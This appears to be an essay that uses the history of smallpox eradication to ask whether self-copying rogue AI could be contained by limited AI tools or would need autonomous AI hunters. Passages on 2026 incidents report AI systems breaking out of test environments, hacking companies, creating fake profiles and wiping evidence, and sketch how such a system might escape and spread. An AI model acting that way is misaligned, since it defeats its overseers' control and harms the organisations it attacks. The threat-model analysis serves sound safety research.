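# Smallpox eradication and outbreak containment as models for pursuing rogue AI

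## What the comparison with smallpox is meant to settle

Smallpox, a contagious and often fatal disease caused by the variola virus, is the only human disease that people have eradicated. The World Health Assembly, the governing body of the World Health Organization, declared it eradicated in 1980, after a campaign in which health workers searched for cases and vaccinated the people around them. The campaign has since become a model for other large undertakings, and some people who worry about artificial intelligence now cite it when discussing an AI system that copies itself from computer to computer without permission. The comparison is meant to settle whether, if such copies spread across the world's machines, people could contain them with AI tools that each do one limited job, or would have to release other AI systems to hunt the copies down on their own judgement.

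The answer matters because the hunters would themselves be powerful AI systems acting quickly on other people's computers. Michael Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a paper for the American research institute RAND, considered "hunter/killer" AI as one response to a system that had spread worldwide. Vermeer judged the idea speculative and warned that people might lose control of the hunter as well. Showing that limited tools are enough would make that risk unnecessary, but if they are not enough, refusing to use a hunter could do more harm than using one.

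Nobody has experience of stopping a rogue AI. AI companies are building emergency brakes, but according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), researchers do not yet know whether humans can stop a system designed to evade them. Planners have had to rely on exercises instead. In Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues' *Infinite Potential* (2025), four groups played a committee of the US National Security Council that had to recommend a response to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. The other source of evidence is history, which is why smallpox is used as a comparison.

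The argument from smallpox is roughly that slow human teams with limited tools have beaten at least one self-copying adversary with global reach. The virus copied itself, crossed every border and had killed people for centuries. The campaign eradicated it with a vaccine, a needle and a great deal of walking and record-keeping. Each tool did one thing and then stopped, and people chose where to use it. The vaccine did contain a live virus, a milder relative of smallpox, but that virus seldom passed from one person to another, and nobody released a second contagion to fight the first.

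The comparison is also political. When the Assembly declared smallpox eradicated, it presented the campaign as proof of how "nations working together in a common cause may further human progress," in a statement reprinted in Think Global Health's *Smallpox Biosecurity in a New Era of Technology*.

The eradication of smallpox proves that a disease can be eradicated, but it is weak evidence that such efforts usually succeed. Walter Dowdle notes in *The Principles of Disease Elimination and Eradication* that earlier campaigns against malaria, yellow fever and yaws all failed. In 1993 an international task force reviewed more than 80 infectious diseases and judged six of them eradicable. Smallpox was therefore better suited to eradication than most diseases, and the comparison holds only to the extent that a self-copying AI would share the features that made it so.

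### What counts as winning

Dowdle, reporting the conclusions of a 1997 workshop on eradication, lists several things that "stopping" a disease can mean, from least to most ambitious. Control reduces a disease to a level that a community can accept, and takes continued effort to maintain. Elimination reduces new cases, or new infections, to zero in one region, and also takes continued effort because the infection can return from outside. Eradication permanently ends new infections worldwide, after which the work can stop. Extinction means that the infectious agent no longer exists in nature or in a laboratory. Dowdle gives smallpox as the example of eradication but gives no example of extinction.

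Containment is a more modest goal than eradication. It means stopping the spread around known cases so that an outbreak shrinks. The smallpox campaign relied on surveillance and containment, which meant finding every case quickly and stopping the spread around it instead of protecting the whole population. The best-known form of this method is ring vaccination, in which health workers vaccinate the contacts of a case, and often the contacts of those contacts, so that the infection has no one left to spread to.

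These terms apply fairly well to software if a "case" is a computer running an unauthorised copy. Elimination would mean that no such computer remained in one company's network or one country. Eradication would mean that none remained anywhere and none would appear later. Extinction would require destroying every stored file from which a person or program could start a new copy. "Containing" a self-copying AI is a lesser goal than the eradication achieved with smallpox, and it helps to distinguish the two.

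### The condition for an outbreak to shrink

The reproduction number, R, is the average number of new infections that one infection causes. Let R be that number when nobody responds, and let s be the share of those infections that the response prevents. Each case then causes R(1 − s) new ones, and the outbreak shrinks when

R(1 − s) < 1, or equivalently s > 1 − 1/R.

If R = 5, the response must prevent more than 1 − 1/5 of infections for the outbreak to shrink, so s must exceed 0.8. If responders prevent 90 percent, each case causes half a new case on average, and 100 cases become 50, then 25, then about 12. If they prevent 70 percent, each case causes one and a half, and the outbreak still grows, from 100 cases to 150, then 225, then about 340.

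The condition is stated in generations, so converting it to calendar time requires the generation time, which is the average time between one infection and the infections it causes. With R = 5 and no response, a single case leads to 3,125 new cases in the fifth generation. That takes ten weeks if a generation lasts two weeks, but only five hours if it lasts one hour.

Speed also affects how large s can be. Suppose that a case infects others at an even pace throughout its infectious period, and that responders stop all further spread from it once they arrive. If they arrive when a fraction f of the period has passed, they prevent a share 1 − f of its infections. With R = 5, they must arrive within the first fifth. They will also miss some cases altogether. If they find a share c of all cases, then s = c(1 − f), and the two shortfalls multiply. A team that finds 95 percent of cases has to reach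 them before about 16 percent of the infectious period is over. A team that finds only 80 percent cannot succeed by this method at any speed. (Ring vaccination eases the demand somewhat, because it protects the people whom a case would have infected, including those near a case that nobody has found yet.)

The choice between limited tools and autonomous hunters depends heavily on this arithmetic. If the infectious period is ten days, the first fifth is two days, which gives a team time to visit, discuss the case and telephone headquarters. If it is ten minutes, the first fifth is two minutes, and waiting for a person to approve each step may use up all of it. People could still protect machines before any copy reached them, but they could not chase copies that were already spreading.

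The formula assumes that every new case comes from an existing one. If a source outside the campaign's reach keeps adding cases, the total never falls to zero, even when R(1 − s) is well below 1. For example, if each case causes half a new one on average and ten more arrive from outside every generation, the outbreak settles at about 20 cases. The formula also assumes that R and s are fixed. An opponent that changes its behaviour when it meets resistance can raise R or lower s, and the earlier calculation then no longer holds.

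### Rogue AI and the means of pursuing it

Writers on AI define "rogue" in different ways. Vermeer applies it to a system that operates both outside human control and in ways that its developers or users did not intend. For Axios, either condition is enough. Yoshua Bengio, in *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, defines a "potentially rogue" AI as an autonomous system that could behave in ways catastrophic for a large fraction of humanity. A definition close to Vermeer's suits the question of containment best. It defines a rogue AI as an AI system acting outside the control of its developer and operator, against their intent. Such a system needs to be pursued even if it has done little damage so far, while one that misreads its instructions but halts when its operator presses a button does not.

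A critic in Fortune (2026) objected to the word "rogue", saying that it carries "a lot of risk", because in one case involving the AI company Anthropic the agents had done exactly what people told them to do. That is a fair complaint about blame, and it matters for prevention too, since a developer can correct bad instructions. It applies less well to another case in the same article, in which the UK's AI Security Institute found that agents under test had created fake profiles, attacked service providers and wiped the evidence. If nobody can call the system off, a responder has the same job whether the trouble began with a careless instruction or with a goal that nobody set.

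A self-replicating AI sets up working copies of itself on other computers without human help. It resembles a worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer without human action, but it can also work out how to get into the next machine. Bengio points out that, unlike any disease, an AI could pool what all its copies learn. A self-replicating AI is not necessarily rogue, since researchers may have told it to copy itself in a laboratory, and a rogue AI may never leave one machine.

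To copy itself, an AI system needs its weights, the very large set of numbers that training produces and that determines how the model behaves. Developers of closed models keep the weights on their own servers, so making a copy elsewhere would require stealing them. Anyone can download and run the weights of an open-weight model, and its developer cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

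A bounded service is a defender's AI tool that does one defined task, such as finding or patching a flaw, and then stops. The idea draws partly on Eric Drexler's argument for building advanced AI as a collection of services instead of a single free-acting agent. An autonomous pursuer is an AI system or program that finds and disables rogue copies on its own judgement, without a person approving each step. The two differ in who makes the decisions, and a bounded service can still be extremely capable. Vermeer classes hunter/killer AI as "tool AI", but a hunter that picked its own targets would be an autonomous pursuer. A wide range of systems falls between the two, such as a tool that patches thousands of machines after a person has approved the patch once.

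### What had happened by October 2026

News reports in 2026 used "rogue" and "escaped" for different kinds of events. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) sorts them into four types: breaking in, breaking out, full escape and insider infiltration. Breaking in means gaining unauthorised access to a computer system, by technical means or by tricking people. Breaking out means leaving the confined environment where a developer was running or testing the AI. By October 2026, when Sourbut wrote, AI systems had done both. Sourbut's main example is the attack by OpenAI's models on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The attack became public in July.

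Full escape and insider infiltration were still hypothetical, though Sourbut thought them "perhaps nearby". In the ordinary sense of the words, full escape would mean an AI running beyond its developer's reach, and insider infiltration would mean an AI working against an organisation from a trusted position inside it. Headlines can easily blur the difference between full escape and other incidents. For example, *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) used "escape" for models that got out of internal tests and hacked companies, which in Sourbut's scheme is breaking out followed by breaking in.

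For AI copies to spread like an epidemic, a system would have to get out, get into other machines, start working copies there and keep them running where its developer could not switch them off. By October 2026, AI systems had taken the first two steps outside the laboratory, but none had fully escaped. The case for either answer therefore has to rest on evidence from laboratory tests, older self-copying programs and diseases.

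Sourbut also offers some support for the more hopeful answer. Break-ins by human criminals and ordinary malicious software already cost trillions of dollars a year, but Sourbut calls the problem largely manageable because defenders find many flaws as early as attackers do and patch them. Finding and patching flaws is close to what a bounded service would do, though it has not yet had to work against an attacker that both copies itself and thinks.

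### Seven features for judging each case

Dowdle names three public health tests for whether a disease is a realistic target: an effective way to interrupt transmission, a practical way to detect infection, and dependence on humans, with no other animal host and no growth in the environment. *Smallpox Eradication*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, is more specific about detection and lists symptoms that people can easily recognise anywhere as a requirement. Sources differ on how strict the third test should be. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *How to use elimination and eradication correctly in infectious disease reporting* (2025) treats a reservoir outside humans as close to disqualifying, and cites influenza, which passes between humans and other species, and tetanus, which occurs in the natural environment. Dowdle allows an exception if the campaign has tools that also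 work on that reservoir.

Those tests were written for germs, which do not plan. An intelligent opponent makes it necessary to spell out some things that doctors could leave unsaid, and the arithmetic above adds speed. The result is seven features:

1. Visible cases: each infection produces signs that searchers can recognise in time to act.
2. A target that does not change in response: the measures that work at the start of the campaign still work at the end.
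3. No reservoir: the infection has no place to persist out of the campaign's reach, such as an animal species, silent carriers or stored samples.
4. Cheap lasting protection: one inexpensive step keeps a host safe for years.
5. Slow spread: people have time to find a case, decide what to do and do it before the next cases appear.
6. Hosts who want to be found: the people who carry the infection, or who own the affected machines, gain by reporting it and accepting help.
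7. Absence that searchers can verify: after the last case, a search can distinguish an infection that has gone from one that has merely gone quiet.

Containment does not need all seven. Responders can hold R(1 − s) below 1 even if a reservoir keeps supplying new cases and they can never prove that the last case has occurred, but they must keep working for as long as that is the situation.

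## How smallpox was ended, 1966 to 1977

In 1966 smallpox still struck 10 to 15 million people a year, in 31 countries and territories with more than a billion inhabitants. That year the World Health Assembly approved special funds for an Intensified Smallpox Eradication Programme, which began on 1 January 1967 with a target of ten years. It missed that target by about ten months. The last person to catch smallpox naturally fell ill in Somalia on 26 October 1977.

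The main record of those years is *Smallpox and its Eradication* (1988), a history that the virologist Frank Fenner and four colleagues wrote for the World Health Organization (WHO). One of the four, Donald Henderson, had led the WHO's smallpox unit, so it is an insiders' account, though it is candid about failures. In the closing chapter, *Lessons and Benefits*, Fenner and colleagues caution that the campaign "cannot serve as a template" for others, because no other human infection combines so many convenient features.

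### Why the disease gave people time

The variola virus had no known animal host, and nobody carried it for long. People who caught it without falling ill did not pass it on, and those who recovered had essentially lifelong immunity. The rash was distinctive enough that searchers could show schoolchildren a picture card and ask whether they had seen it. Survivors often kept pockmarks and a successful vaccination left a scar, so surveyors could learn where the disease had been and whom the vaccinators had missed. Fenner and colleagues report in *Western and Central Africa* that surveys in 1968 and 1969 found pockmarks on about a quarter of people in northern Nigeria but only 3 percent in Togo. This strengthened a suspicion that northern Nigeria was the region's main source of infection.

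The virus also spread slowly. An infected person usually felt well for about twelve days, then had a fever for a few days, and spread little virus until the rash appeared. Each round of cases therefore came about two weeks after the last. COVID-19 and polio, by contrast, can spread before symptoms appear. Vaccination produced immunity in roughly 7 to 12 days, so a dose given in the first few days after exposure could still prevent the illness or make it milder.

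Smallpox spread less readily than most doctors had believed. In West Africa, one case rarely infected as many as three other people. Lane, an epidemiologist at the United States Communicable Disease Center (CDC), describes the virus often lasting six or more generations of infection in groups of as few as 200 people. If each case infects three others, responders must prevent more than two-thirds of infections to end an outbreak.

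These delays meant that a team could arrive late and still succeed. Suppose a patient's rash appears on day 0 and the patient infects two relatives during the first week. The relatives fall ill around day 14. A team that arrives then is too late to help those two, but the vaccine can still protect the people they are starting to expose. If the team finds and vaccinates all of those people, the outbreak ends at three cases, after one generation of spread. If the infection had a generation time of one day, the same team would arrive fourteen generations late.

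### From vaccinating everyone to finding cases

The original plan was to rely on mass vaccination and use surveillance mainly in the final phase. The United States paid for campaigns in 20 countries in western and central Africa, and the CDC directed the technical work. The American programme had begun as a measles project, and CDC staff added smallpox because they thought eradicating it was a more lasting goal.

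In December 1966 a missionary told William Foege, a CDC doctor in eastern Nigeria, and two colleagues about smallpox in a small village. Most of their supplies had not arrived, and Foege was short of vaccine, according to PRI's The World (2013). The team borrowed transport and vaccinated people in the village and along nearby roads. The outbreak ended in four weeks, after 19 cases. Missionaries with a radio network then helped the team find two more outbreaks, of 14 and 5 cases, and each ended within three weeks. The World also notes that the British had suggested a similar method in the 1890s.

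The team expected many more reports from the area, but none came. The last recorded smallpox epidemic there was in 1950, although few people away from the roads had been vaccinated since. The new infection had come from the north five months earlier and spread south slowly, with as many as four generations of cases in a single family compound. Foege and colleagues decided to concentrate on places with known cases. By the end of June 1967, transmission in eastern Nigeria appeared to have stopped, after they had vaccinated only 750,000 of its 12 million people, about 6 percent.

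Foege proposed in June 1968 that the whole region should put finding and containing outbreaks first, starting in September and October, when outbreaks would be at their seasonal low. Every country except Nigeria agreed. In nine countries with smallpox, active searching found 5 percent of known cases in the first half of 1968 and about two-thirds in October and November. The region's last known case came in May 1970.

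### India finds how much smallpox it has

India had run a national eradication programme since 1962, relying on mass vaccination. The health minister, Karan Singh, told the Parliament of India (1974) that the country had still recorded 88,069 cases and 15,417 deaths in 1973. That autumn the government and the WHO began searching whole states for smallpox. According to *India and the Himalayan Area*, the history's chapter on that campaign, one worker covered one village, or one section of a town, each day. The worker showed the picture card to village leaders, watchmen, teachers, pupils and people in tea-shops, then called at two or three houses in each of four parts of the village and in the section where the poorest families lived. Supervisors checked the most remote villages, on the assumption that good work there meant good work elsewhere.

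The results of the first October searches were alarming. Uttar Pradesh had reported 354 cases in the preceding week and Bihar 134, but searchers found 5,989 in Uttar Pradesh and 3,826 in Bihar. The searches covered the previous two months rather than one week, but they still showed how few cases the routine reports had captured. Encouragingly, only 1.3 percent of villages in Uttar Pradesh and 0.9 percent in Bihar had an outbreak, so most people lived in villages without a known outbreak.

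The campaign nearly failed in early 1974, when smallpox spread through Bihar while drought, floods, political unrest, an airline strike, a railway strike and a fuel shortage hampered the staff. By early May the state had 4,921 active outbreaks, and more than 7 percent of its villages and towns had smallpox. The campaign had too few teams to visit more than a small proportion of the outbreaks. Teams that did arrive vaccinated only the nearest 20 or 30 houses, and they missed many residents who were out in the fields or hiding.

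Seasonal workers who developed a fever in Jamshedpur, a steel city in southern Bihar, went home, often 300 to 800 kilometres away, and broke out in the rash among their families. Smallpox's slow onset gave health workers time to respond, but it also let sick people travel before the rash appeared. Infections from Jamshedpur led to 300 outbreaks and at least 2,000 cases in 11 Indian states and Nepal.

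Bihar's health minister wanted to return to vaccinating everybody. Senior staff argued against it without success, until an Indian doctor remarked that when a house caught fire in the village where he grew up, people put water on that house and not on every house. The minister gave the strategy one more month. (Foege uses the same comparison in the memoir *House on Fire*.)

The programme then recruited more supervisors and containment teams, with money from the Swedish government and the industrial group Tata. It also introduced "containment books". Staff used them to list every person in the 500 houses around an infected household, or 1,000 in a town, and returned until they had vaccinated everyone. At the end of June 1974 India had 6,401 pending outbreaks, meaning places with a case in the past few weeks. It had 2,124 at the end of September and 285 at the end of December. Smallpox normally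 declined during the summer monsoon, which explains some of the early fall. The season does not explain the further fall to 113 by the end of February 1975, because smallpox usually spread fastest in those months.

Fenner and colleagues also give figures for how quickly the programme found outbreaks and how long they lasted:

| Period | Outbreaks found within 14 days of the first case | Outbreaks lasting less than a month |
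|---|---:|---:|
| July–December 1973 | 38% | 73% |
| January–June 1974 | 60% | 76% |
| July–December 1974 | 53% | 83% |
| January–June 1975 | 67% | 87% |

The programme aimed to find 75 percent of outbreaks within 14 days but never reached that target. Even in its final months, it took more than 14 days to find a third of them. It still succeeded, because outbreaks grew so slowly that they were usually small even when the response came late. Four-fifths of the outbreaks in 1975 involved no more than four people. According to Brilliant's *Management of Smallpox Eradication in India*, the rash of India's last patient appeared on 24 May 1975.

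Retellings of the searches tend to exaggerate their scale. University of Michigan Library's *India Engages the Pandemic* describes workers visiting all 100 million Indian households each month by late 1974, with more than 130,000 people taking part. Fenner and colleagues give about 81,000 workers per search for that year, and write that searchers visited only a sample of houses until January 1975. Their more modest account is closer to the programme's working papers. The effort was still huge, and a single nationwide search needed eight tonnes of forms.

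### Bangladesh, Ethiopia and Somalia

East Pakistan had stopped smallpox in 1970. After the war that made it Bangladesh, refugees returning from India brought the disease back. One of the government's own policies hindered eradication, because it held vaccinators responsible for smallpox in their areas and punished them for reporting it. A May 1972 survey in one badly affected subdistrict found that more than 90 percent of cases had gone unreported, according to Indiana University Libraries' *Bangladesh*. The government dropped the policy and in August 1974 began offering citizens 50 taka, about six dollars, for reporting an outbreak. Floods and famine that year set off new epidemics, and the country mobilised its health staff nationally in February 1975. Later that year, Rahima Banu, a three-year-old on Bhola Island, became the last person to catch variola major, the severe form of the disease.

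That left Ethiopia, where a milder form, variola minor, persisted across a vast area with few roads. Local volunteers and teams in helicopters ended the last outbreak there in August 1976, in the Ogaden desert. By then war and refugees had carried the virus into Somalia, where Ali Maow Maalin, a 23-year-old cook, became the last person to catch smallpox naturally. Searches continued for several more years before the WHO certified that the disease was gone.

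The campaign was cheap for what it achieved. In western and central Africa it cost about 14 US cents per inhabitant. But the campaign was always short of cash. The WHO had forecast that it would need US$48.5 million in international aid, and the final figure for 1967 to 1979 was about US$98 million, of which US$34 million came from the WHO's regular budget, as Fenner and colleagues record in *The Intensified Programme, 1967-1980*. In February 1976, with known smallpox confined to Ethiopia, Henderson warned that the money for the programme there would run out in April or May.

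### One outbreak, from report to all-clear

By January 1975 India had so few outbreaks left that the government could treat each as a national emergency. Its "Operation Smallpox Zero" instructions set out what to do when someone reported a rash with fever. The steps below also include practices that field staff had already adopted.

1. Report. A villager, a searcher or somebody at a weekly market reports a suspected case, and the local health centre enters it in a "rumour register". The first person to report a new outbreak earns 100 rupees, which was twenty days' pay for a temporary search worker.
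2. Confirmation. The local health officer visits at once and an epidemiologist checks the diagnosis. If they are unsure, they treat it as smallpox. Staff cable confirmed outbreaks to the state capital and New Delhi, and send samples from one or two patients to a laboratory.
3. Isolation. The patient stays at home. Four locally hired "watchguards" work in pairs, day and night, to keep the patient in and vaccinate anyone who insists on visiting. They keep an hourly log. Staff can supply the family with food so that nobody has to leave for it.
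4. Listing. The team writes down every resident of the village. One supervisor and two vaccinators follow household contacts who have gone elsewhere. Epidemiologists also work backwards, looking for the person whom the patient met 7 to 17 days before falling ill, because that person may belong to an outbreak that nobody has found.
5. Vaccination. A team of 15 to 20 or more finishes the village within two or three days, then vaccinates everyone within a mile. That usually means 4,000 to 5,000 people in the countryside and 80,000 in a city.
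6. Watch on the ring. Searchers visit every house within ten miles, an area that usually takes in 300 to 600 villages. Two weeks later they repeat the search within five miles, to catch people who were incubating the disease the first time. Three or four workers camp in the village until the last patient's scabs have fallen off, and the outbreak stays on the pending list until six weeks after the last case began. Any new case more than 21 days after discovery brings a visit from a central team.

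The WHO epidemiologist Zdeněk Ježek estimated that one such operation cost about US$2,700, not including the vaccine. Jeeps and petrol cost more than the watchguards, searchers and vaccinators combined.

The vaccination ring in this procedure extended well beyond a patient's immediate contacts. When teams in Bihar vaccinated only the nearest households in early 1974, smallpox spread beyond them. By 1975, the ring around a city outbreak could contain more people than many towns.

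### How much credit the rings deserve

The smallpox campaign in eastern Nigeria included mass vaccination in well-chosen places, although the best-known account uses the region as its usual proof that ring vaccination deserves nearly all the credit. After the first village outbreaks, the team vaccinated 46,500 people in a week in and around the northern town of Abakaliki. In June 1967 it ran a mass campaign around Enugu, the last place with continuing transmission. Earlier campaigns by mobile teams had also raised immunity in the region to some extent.

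Elsewhere in western Africa, smallpox cases began to fall before the strategy changed. By June 1968 vaccinators had reached some 40 million people, about 35 percent of the population. Countries had reported 2,312 cases that year by the end of May, down from 4,071 in the same months of 1967. Teams kept vaccinating after containment took priority, giving another 33 million smallpox vaccinations in 1969 and 22 million in 1970.

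Nigeria provides the nearest thing to a comparison, because it put mass vaccination first while its neighbours put containing outbreaks first. Reported cases there fell to between 5 and 16 a month in the spring of 1969, and none were reported after July. As staff prepared to leave for a celebration planned for March 1970, a 14-year-old girl entered a hospital in Kaduna with unmistakable smallpox. Searchers traced the infection to her home town, Amayo, where they found 48 more cases, then 12 in nearby villages and 9 in the city of Ilorin. Families had hidden patients, and one village chief had denied there were any cases for fear of losing his position. Vaccination coverage in the area had been poor. Mass vaccination had brought Nigeria close to zero cases, but staff had to search for the people it had missed and contain the outbreak to end it.

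A small addition to the earlier formula explains why the two methods are hard to separate. If vaccination has already protected a share v of the people whom a case would otherwise infect, the outbreak shrinks when

R(1 − v)(1 − s) < 1.

With R = 5 and nobody immune, responders must prevent 80 percent of infections. That falls to 60 percent if half the population is immune, and to about 33 percent if 70 percent is immune. A less effective response can therefore succeed where many people have already been vaccinated. These figures apply when immune people are spread evenly, which was seldom the case. In northern Nigeria, vaccinators had largely missed the semi-nomadic Fulani herders, and the virus persisted among them.

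India is the stronger evidence for surveillance and containment. Years of mass vaccination had left the country's south almost free of smallpox but had not cleared Bihar or Uttar Pradesh, where the population was dense and always moving. Surveillance and containment cleared both states, though the population was already partly immune. Studies in Pakistan in 1966 and 1967 had independently found that smallpox spread slowly and in clusters, so the programme's leaders had not simply imported the idea from Nigeria. *International health and the limits of its global influence* criticises "heroic tropes" about the CDC that play down its work in East Pakistan.

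Epidemiologists debated ring vaccination again in 2002, when the United States was preparing for a possible smallpox attack by terrorists. The official plan was to isolate patients, vaccinate their contacts and widen vaccination only if that failed. Edward Kaplan, David Craft and Lawrence Wein modelled an attack on a city of 10 million and concluded that immediate mass vaccination would work far better. They argued that tracing could fall behind, because tracers can interview only so many people a day and the vaccine helps an infected contact only in the first few days. If each patient has 50 contacts and the city can trace 5,000 people a day, tracers can keep up with 100 new patients a day. At 200, the queue grows by 5,000 people a day and tracers start to reach contacts too late. The share of infections prevented then falls as cases rise, so a method that works on a small outbreak can fail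 on a large one.

A critic quoted in CIDRAP's *Study says mass vaccination far better than targeted response in smallpox attack* replied that investigators would ask patients about all their activities and so might reach more contacts than the model assumed. The critic did not know how much difference this would make. Halloran, Longini and colleagues (2002), in *Containing bioterrorist smallpox*, simulated a structured community and found that targeted vaccination prevented more cases per dose than mass vaccination in every scenario. According to HealthDay's *Study mass vaccination unnecessary for smallpox* (2002), vaccinating 80 percent of the simulated community of 2,000 before the first case would leave 12 to 20 cases. A targeted plan begun after the first case would leave 26 if about 60 percent of people still had some immunity from old vaccinations.

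Kaplan and colleagues wanted the fewest cases after a large attack, while the finding about doses concerns efficiency, which matters most when vaccine is scarce or has dangerous side effects. Emory University's *Targeted Smallpox Vaccinations* says that the targeted strategy would be desirable if the outcome were equally good, and that the necessary immunity could come partly from vaccinating emergency workers and volunteers beforehand. Events in Bihar fit both models. In May 1974, with thousands of active outbreaks, the teams fell behind in the way Kaplan and colleagues feared. Eight months later, with about a hundred outbreaks and a partly immune population, ring vaccination contained them.

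Nobody ran a randomised trial of ring vaccination against smallpox. The closest evidence comes from Ebola, another disease that spreads mainly from people who are visibly ill. In *Efficacy and effectiveness of an rVSV-vectored vaccine in preventing Ebola virus disease*, Henao-Restrepo, Camacho and colleagues (2017) tested a new vaccine in Guinea's capital, Conakry, and eight surrounding prefectures. When a new case appeared, the team listed the patient's contacts and the contacts of those contacts, and randomly assigned the whole group to vaccination either immediately or 21 days later. Everyone knew which groups had received the vaccine. From the tenth day onwards, there were no cases among people vaccinated immediately, compared with 16 in the groups that waited.

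Science News' *Ebola vaccine proves effective, final trial results show* reports that none of the 5,837 people vaccinated in the trial became infected between 10 and 84 days later. Many of them would have escaped Ebola anyway, so the comparison between rings vaccinated immediately and rings vaccinated after a delay is more informative. That comparison is good evidence that ring vaccination protects people when the vaccine is effective and teams can find the contacts. It does not settle the dispute about smallpox, because no group in the trial received mass vaccination.

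### Judgement, rewards and force

The campaign's tools were simple, but using them took a great deal of judgement. Fenner and colleagues attribute much of the WHO's success to recruiting capable staff and giving them "substantial latitude to make decisions". In India, each special epidemiologist had a jeep, a driver, an assistant and a cash advance to spend at their own discretion. This broke with normal practice, and Fenner and colleagues rank it among the most important steps in the programme. Stephen Jones, an American epidemiologist, used his advance to rent a house and buy rice for a family of beggars with smallpox, who would otherwise have carried the disease from village to village. Administrators had already rejected the idea when Jones did this, but the programme later adopted it for hundreds of families.

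Some judgements depended on knowing local customs. In the Bihar village of Painathi in 1975, a father hid his sick baby and lied to the doctors. One of them, Dr Khan, went to the door and asked for a glass of water. When the family refused, Khan knew there was smallpox inside, because members of their religious sect gave nothing away while a patient was in the house.

People also needed reasons to cooperate. Some Indian states had offered rewards for reporting outbreaks before October 1974, but these had little effect because health workers kept quiet about them, hoping to claim the money themselves. The programme responded by paying both the person who reported an outbreak and the health worker who received the report. It paid watchguards only at the end of their duty, and if one of a group of four was missing, it dismissed all four without pay. These efforts raised the public's share of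 reports, but most discoveries in India still came from searches and field visits in the first half of 1975.

Governments cooperated out of self-interest. The Soviet Union had proposed global eradication in 1958 and later gave very large quantities of vaccine to countries in Asia and Africa. The United States paid for nearly all the international aid to western and central Africa. Both Cold War rivals stood to gain, because as long as smallpox could enter any country, rich countries had to keep vaccinating their own people. Even the two sides in Nigeria's civil war arranged cease-fires so that vaccine could cross the lines.

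Some of the pursuit was coercive. The Painathi team had earlier climbed over the compound wall and vaccinated the hidden baby's family by force. At Pawapuri, a Jain pilgrimage site in Bihar where smallpox had infected forty households, military police sealed off the village and guards kept out unvaccinated pilgrims. The India Forum (2020) calls the new approach "search and destroy", and says the authorities were supposed to feed the people they confined and make up their lost wages. The historian Paul Greenough documented a night-time raid in Bihar in 1975, when health officials went with police to vaccinate a tribal family. Nepali Times' *How Nepal eradicated the smallpox virus*, which cites the case, says such coercion was not common in South Asia. Juran, Trivedi and Kolivras (2017) are more critical in *Considering the "public" in public health*, arguing that the Indian programme stripped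 people of human rights through coercion, forcible vaccination and quarantine.

Nobody has measured how much this force contributed. Outbreaks in India fell most steeply between June and November 1974, before the strictest cordons of the following winter, which suggests the programme could have come close to success with less force. The force may also have made people warier of later vaccination campaigns.

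The smallpox campaign therefore does not show that pursuing a rogue AI can succeed without agency. The vaccine and needle were tools that did one job and stopped, but the epidemiologists using them chose which village to enter, whom to confine and when to break a rule, without asking headquarters each time. The campaign needed no artificial agents, but it relied on people who made the kinds of decisions an autonomous pursuer would make. Their conduct in Bihar also shows that pursuers with wide discretion can overstep it even when they are human and their supervisors visit often.

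Someone who favours bounded services could reply that people would still direct them, as they directed the needles. That is a fair reply if the decisions remain few and slow enough for people to make. In Bihar, people could keep up with the decisions when 205 outbreaks were pending at the end of 1974, but not when 4,921 were pending in May of that year.

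## How smallpox was certified as gone

When Ali Maow Maalin fell ill in October 1977, nobody could know that the chain of infection ended with him. Governments would stop vaccinating only if they believed the disease was gone, and many health officials had doubted throughout the campaign that eradication was possible. The WHO needed evidence that would persuade people with no stake in the programme. *The Certification of Eradication*, another chapter of the history by Fenner and colleagues, describes how it got that evidence. Fenner also chaired the commission that gave the final verdict.

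### The two-year rule

In 1967 a group of WHO experts decided that a country with active surveillance should wait at least two years after its last known case before anyone judged it free of smallpox. Malaria programmes used three years. The group settled on two without much discussion, and Fenner and colleagues call the choice arbitrary. Experience soon supported it, though. In Brazil, Indonesia and Nigeria, staff found outbreaks after they thought transmission had stopped, but the longest gap was 34 weeks, about a third of the required wait.

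The experts defined eradication as the end of clinical illness, which searchers could look for. This definition suited smallpox because the disease had no animal host or silent carriers. Fenner and colleagues note that it would be useless for tuberculosis, which can stay latent for years, or for plague, which persists in animals.

### Searching for a disease that had gone

Each country's own health service did most of the work. Staff searched for unreported cases, especially near the last known outbreaks, along borders and in districts with poor health care. They usually tried to cover communities containing at least 20 to 25 percent of the population. In the last countries to eliminate smallpox, including India and Somalia, they searched house to house several times. Other staff then checked the searchers' work by revisiting a random selection of up to a tenth of the villages covered.

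Variola major left lasting pockmarks on the faces of about 70 percent of survivors, so surveyors examined children and asked when each scarred child had been ill. A pockmarked child born after the last known case would have shown that smallpox had continued to spread. In western Africa the surveys included all children up to 15, which also tested the surveyors. Some of the older children must have caught smallpox while it was still common, so a team that found no pockmarks had probably not looked properly. National teams surveyed 39 countries in Africa and Asia and found no child who had caught smallpox after the last reported case.

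Pockmarks were little help in Brazil, Ethiopia and Somalia, where the recent cases had been variola minor. In a study in Somalia, only 7 percent of patients had clear scarring a year after they recovered. Staff in such countries tracked chickenpox instead, because doctors sometimes confused the two diseases. A system that picked up most chickenpox would very likely have picked up smallpox too.

Health workers recorded suspicious rashes in rumour registers and sent samples to laboratories in Atlanta and Moscow. The two laboratories tested 288 specimens in 1974 and 4,650 in 1978, and none tested positive after October 1977. Rumours from outside official channels also mattered. In 1971 an American epidemiologist spotted smallpox in a television news film about a refugee camp in West Bengal before the government or the WHO knew of the outbreak.

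Rewards rose as cases became rarer. In 1978 the WHO offered US$1,000 to the first person to report a confirmed case that had spread from another person. Reports arrived from as far away as France and the United States, but all were false alarms. Supervisors also used the local rewards to check on their teams. They asked villagers how large the reward was, and because the amount changed from time to time, the answers showed how recently news of the campaign had reached them.

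### Outside judges

The WHO sent commissions of foreign experts to judge whether each country's surveillance would have caught smallpox if it had been there. The first commission, for South America in 1973, worked poorly. Brazil's own secretary of public health chaired it, and it examined the records superficially and recommended that the continent keep vaccinating as before. It still concluded correctly that smallpox was gone.

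The following year, the WHO invited members for Indonesia from Australia and Malaysia, the countries most at risk if smallpox remained in Indonesia. One had heard rumours of cases in Sumatra, and another thought the disease was almost certainly present in the slums of Jakarta. The WHO welcomed their doubts, since a favourable verdict from sceptics would be more convincing. A senior Indonesian health official, Julie Sulianti Saroso, told them to "go anywhere, with anyone, and make any inquiries".

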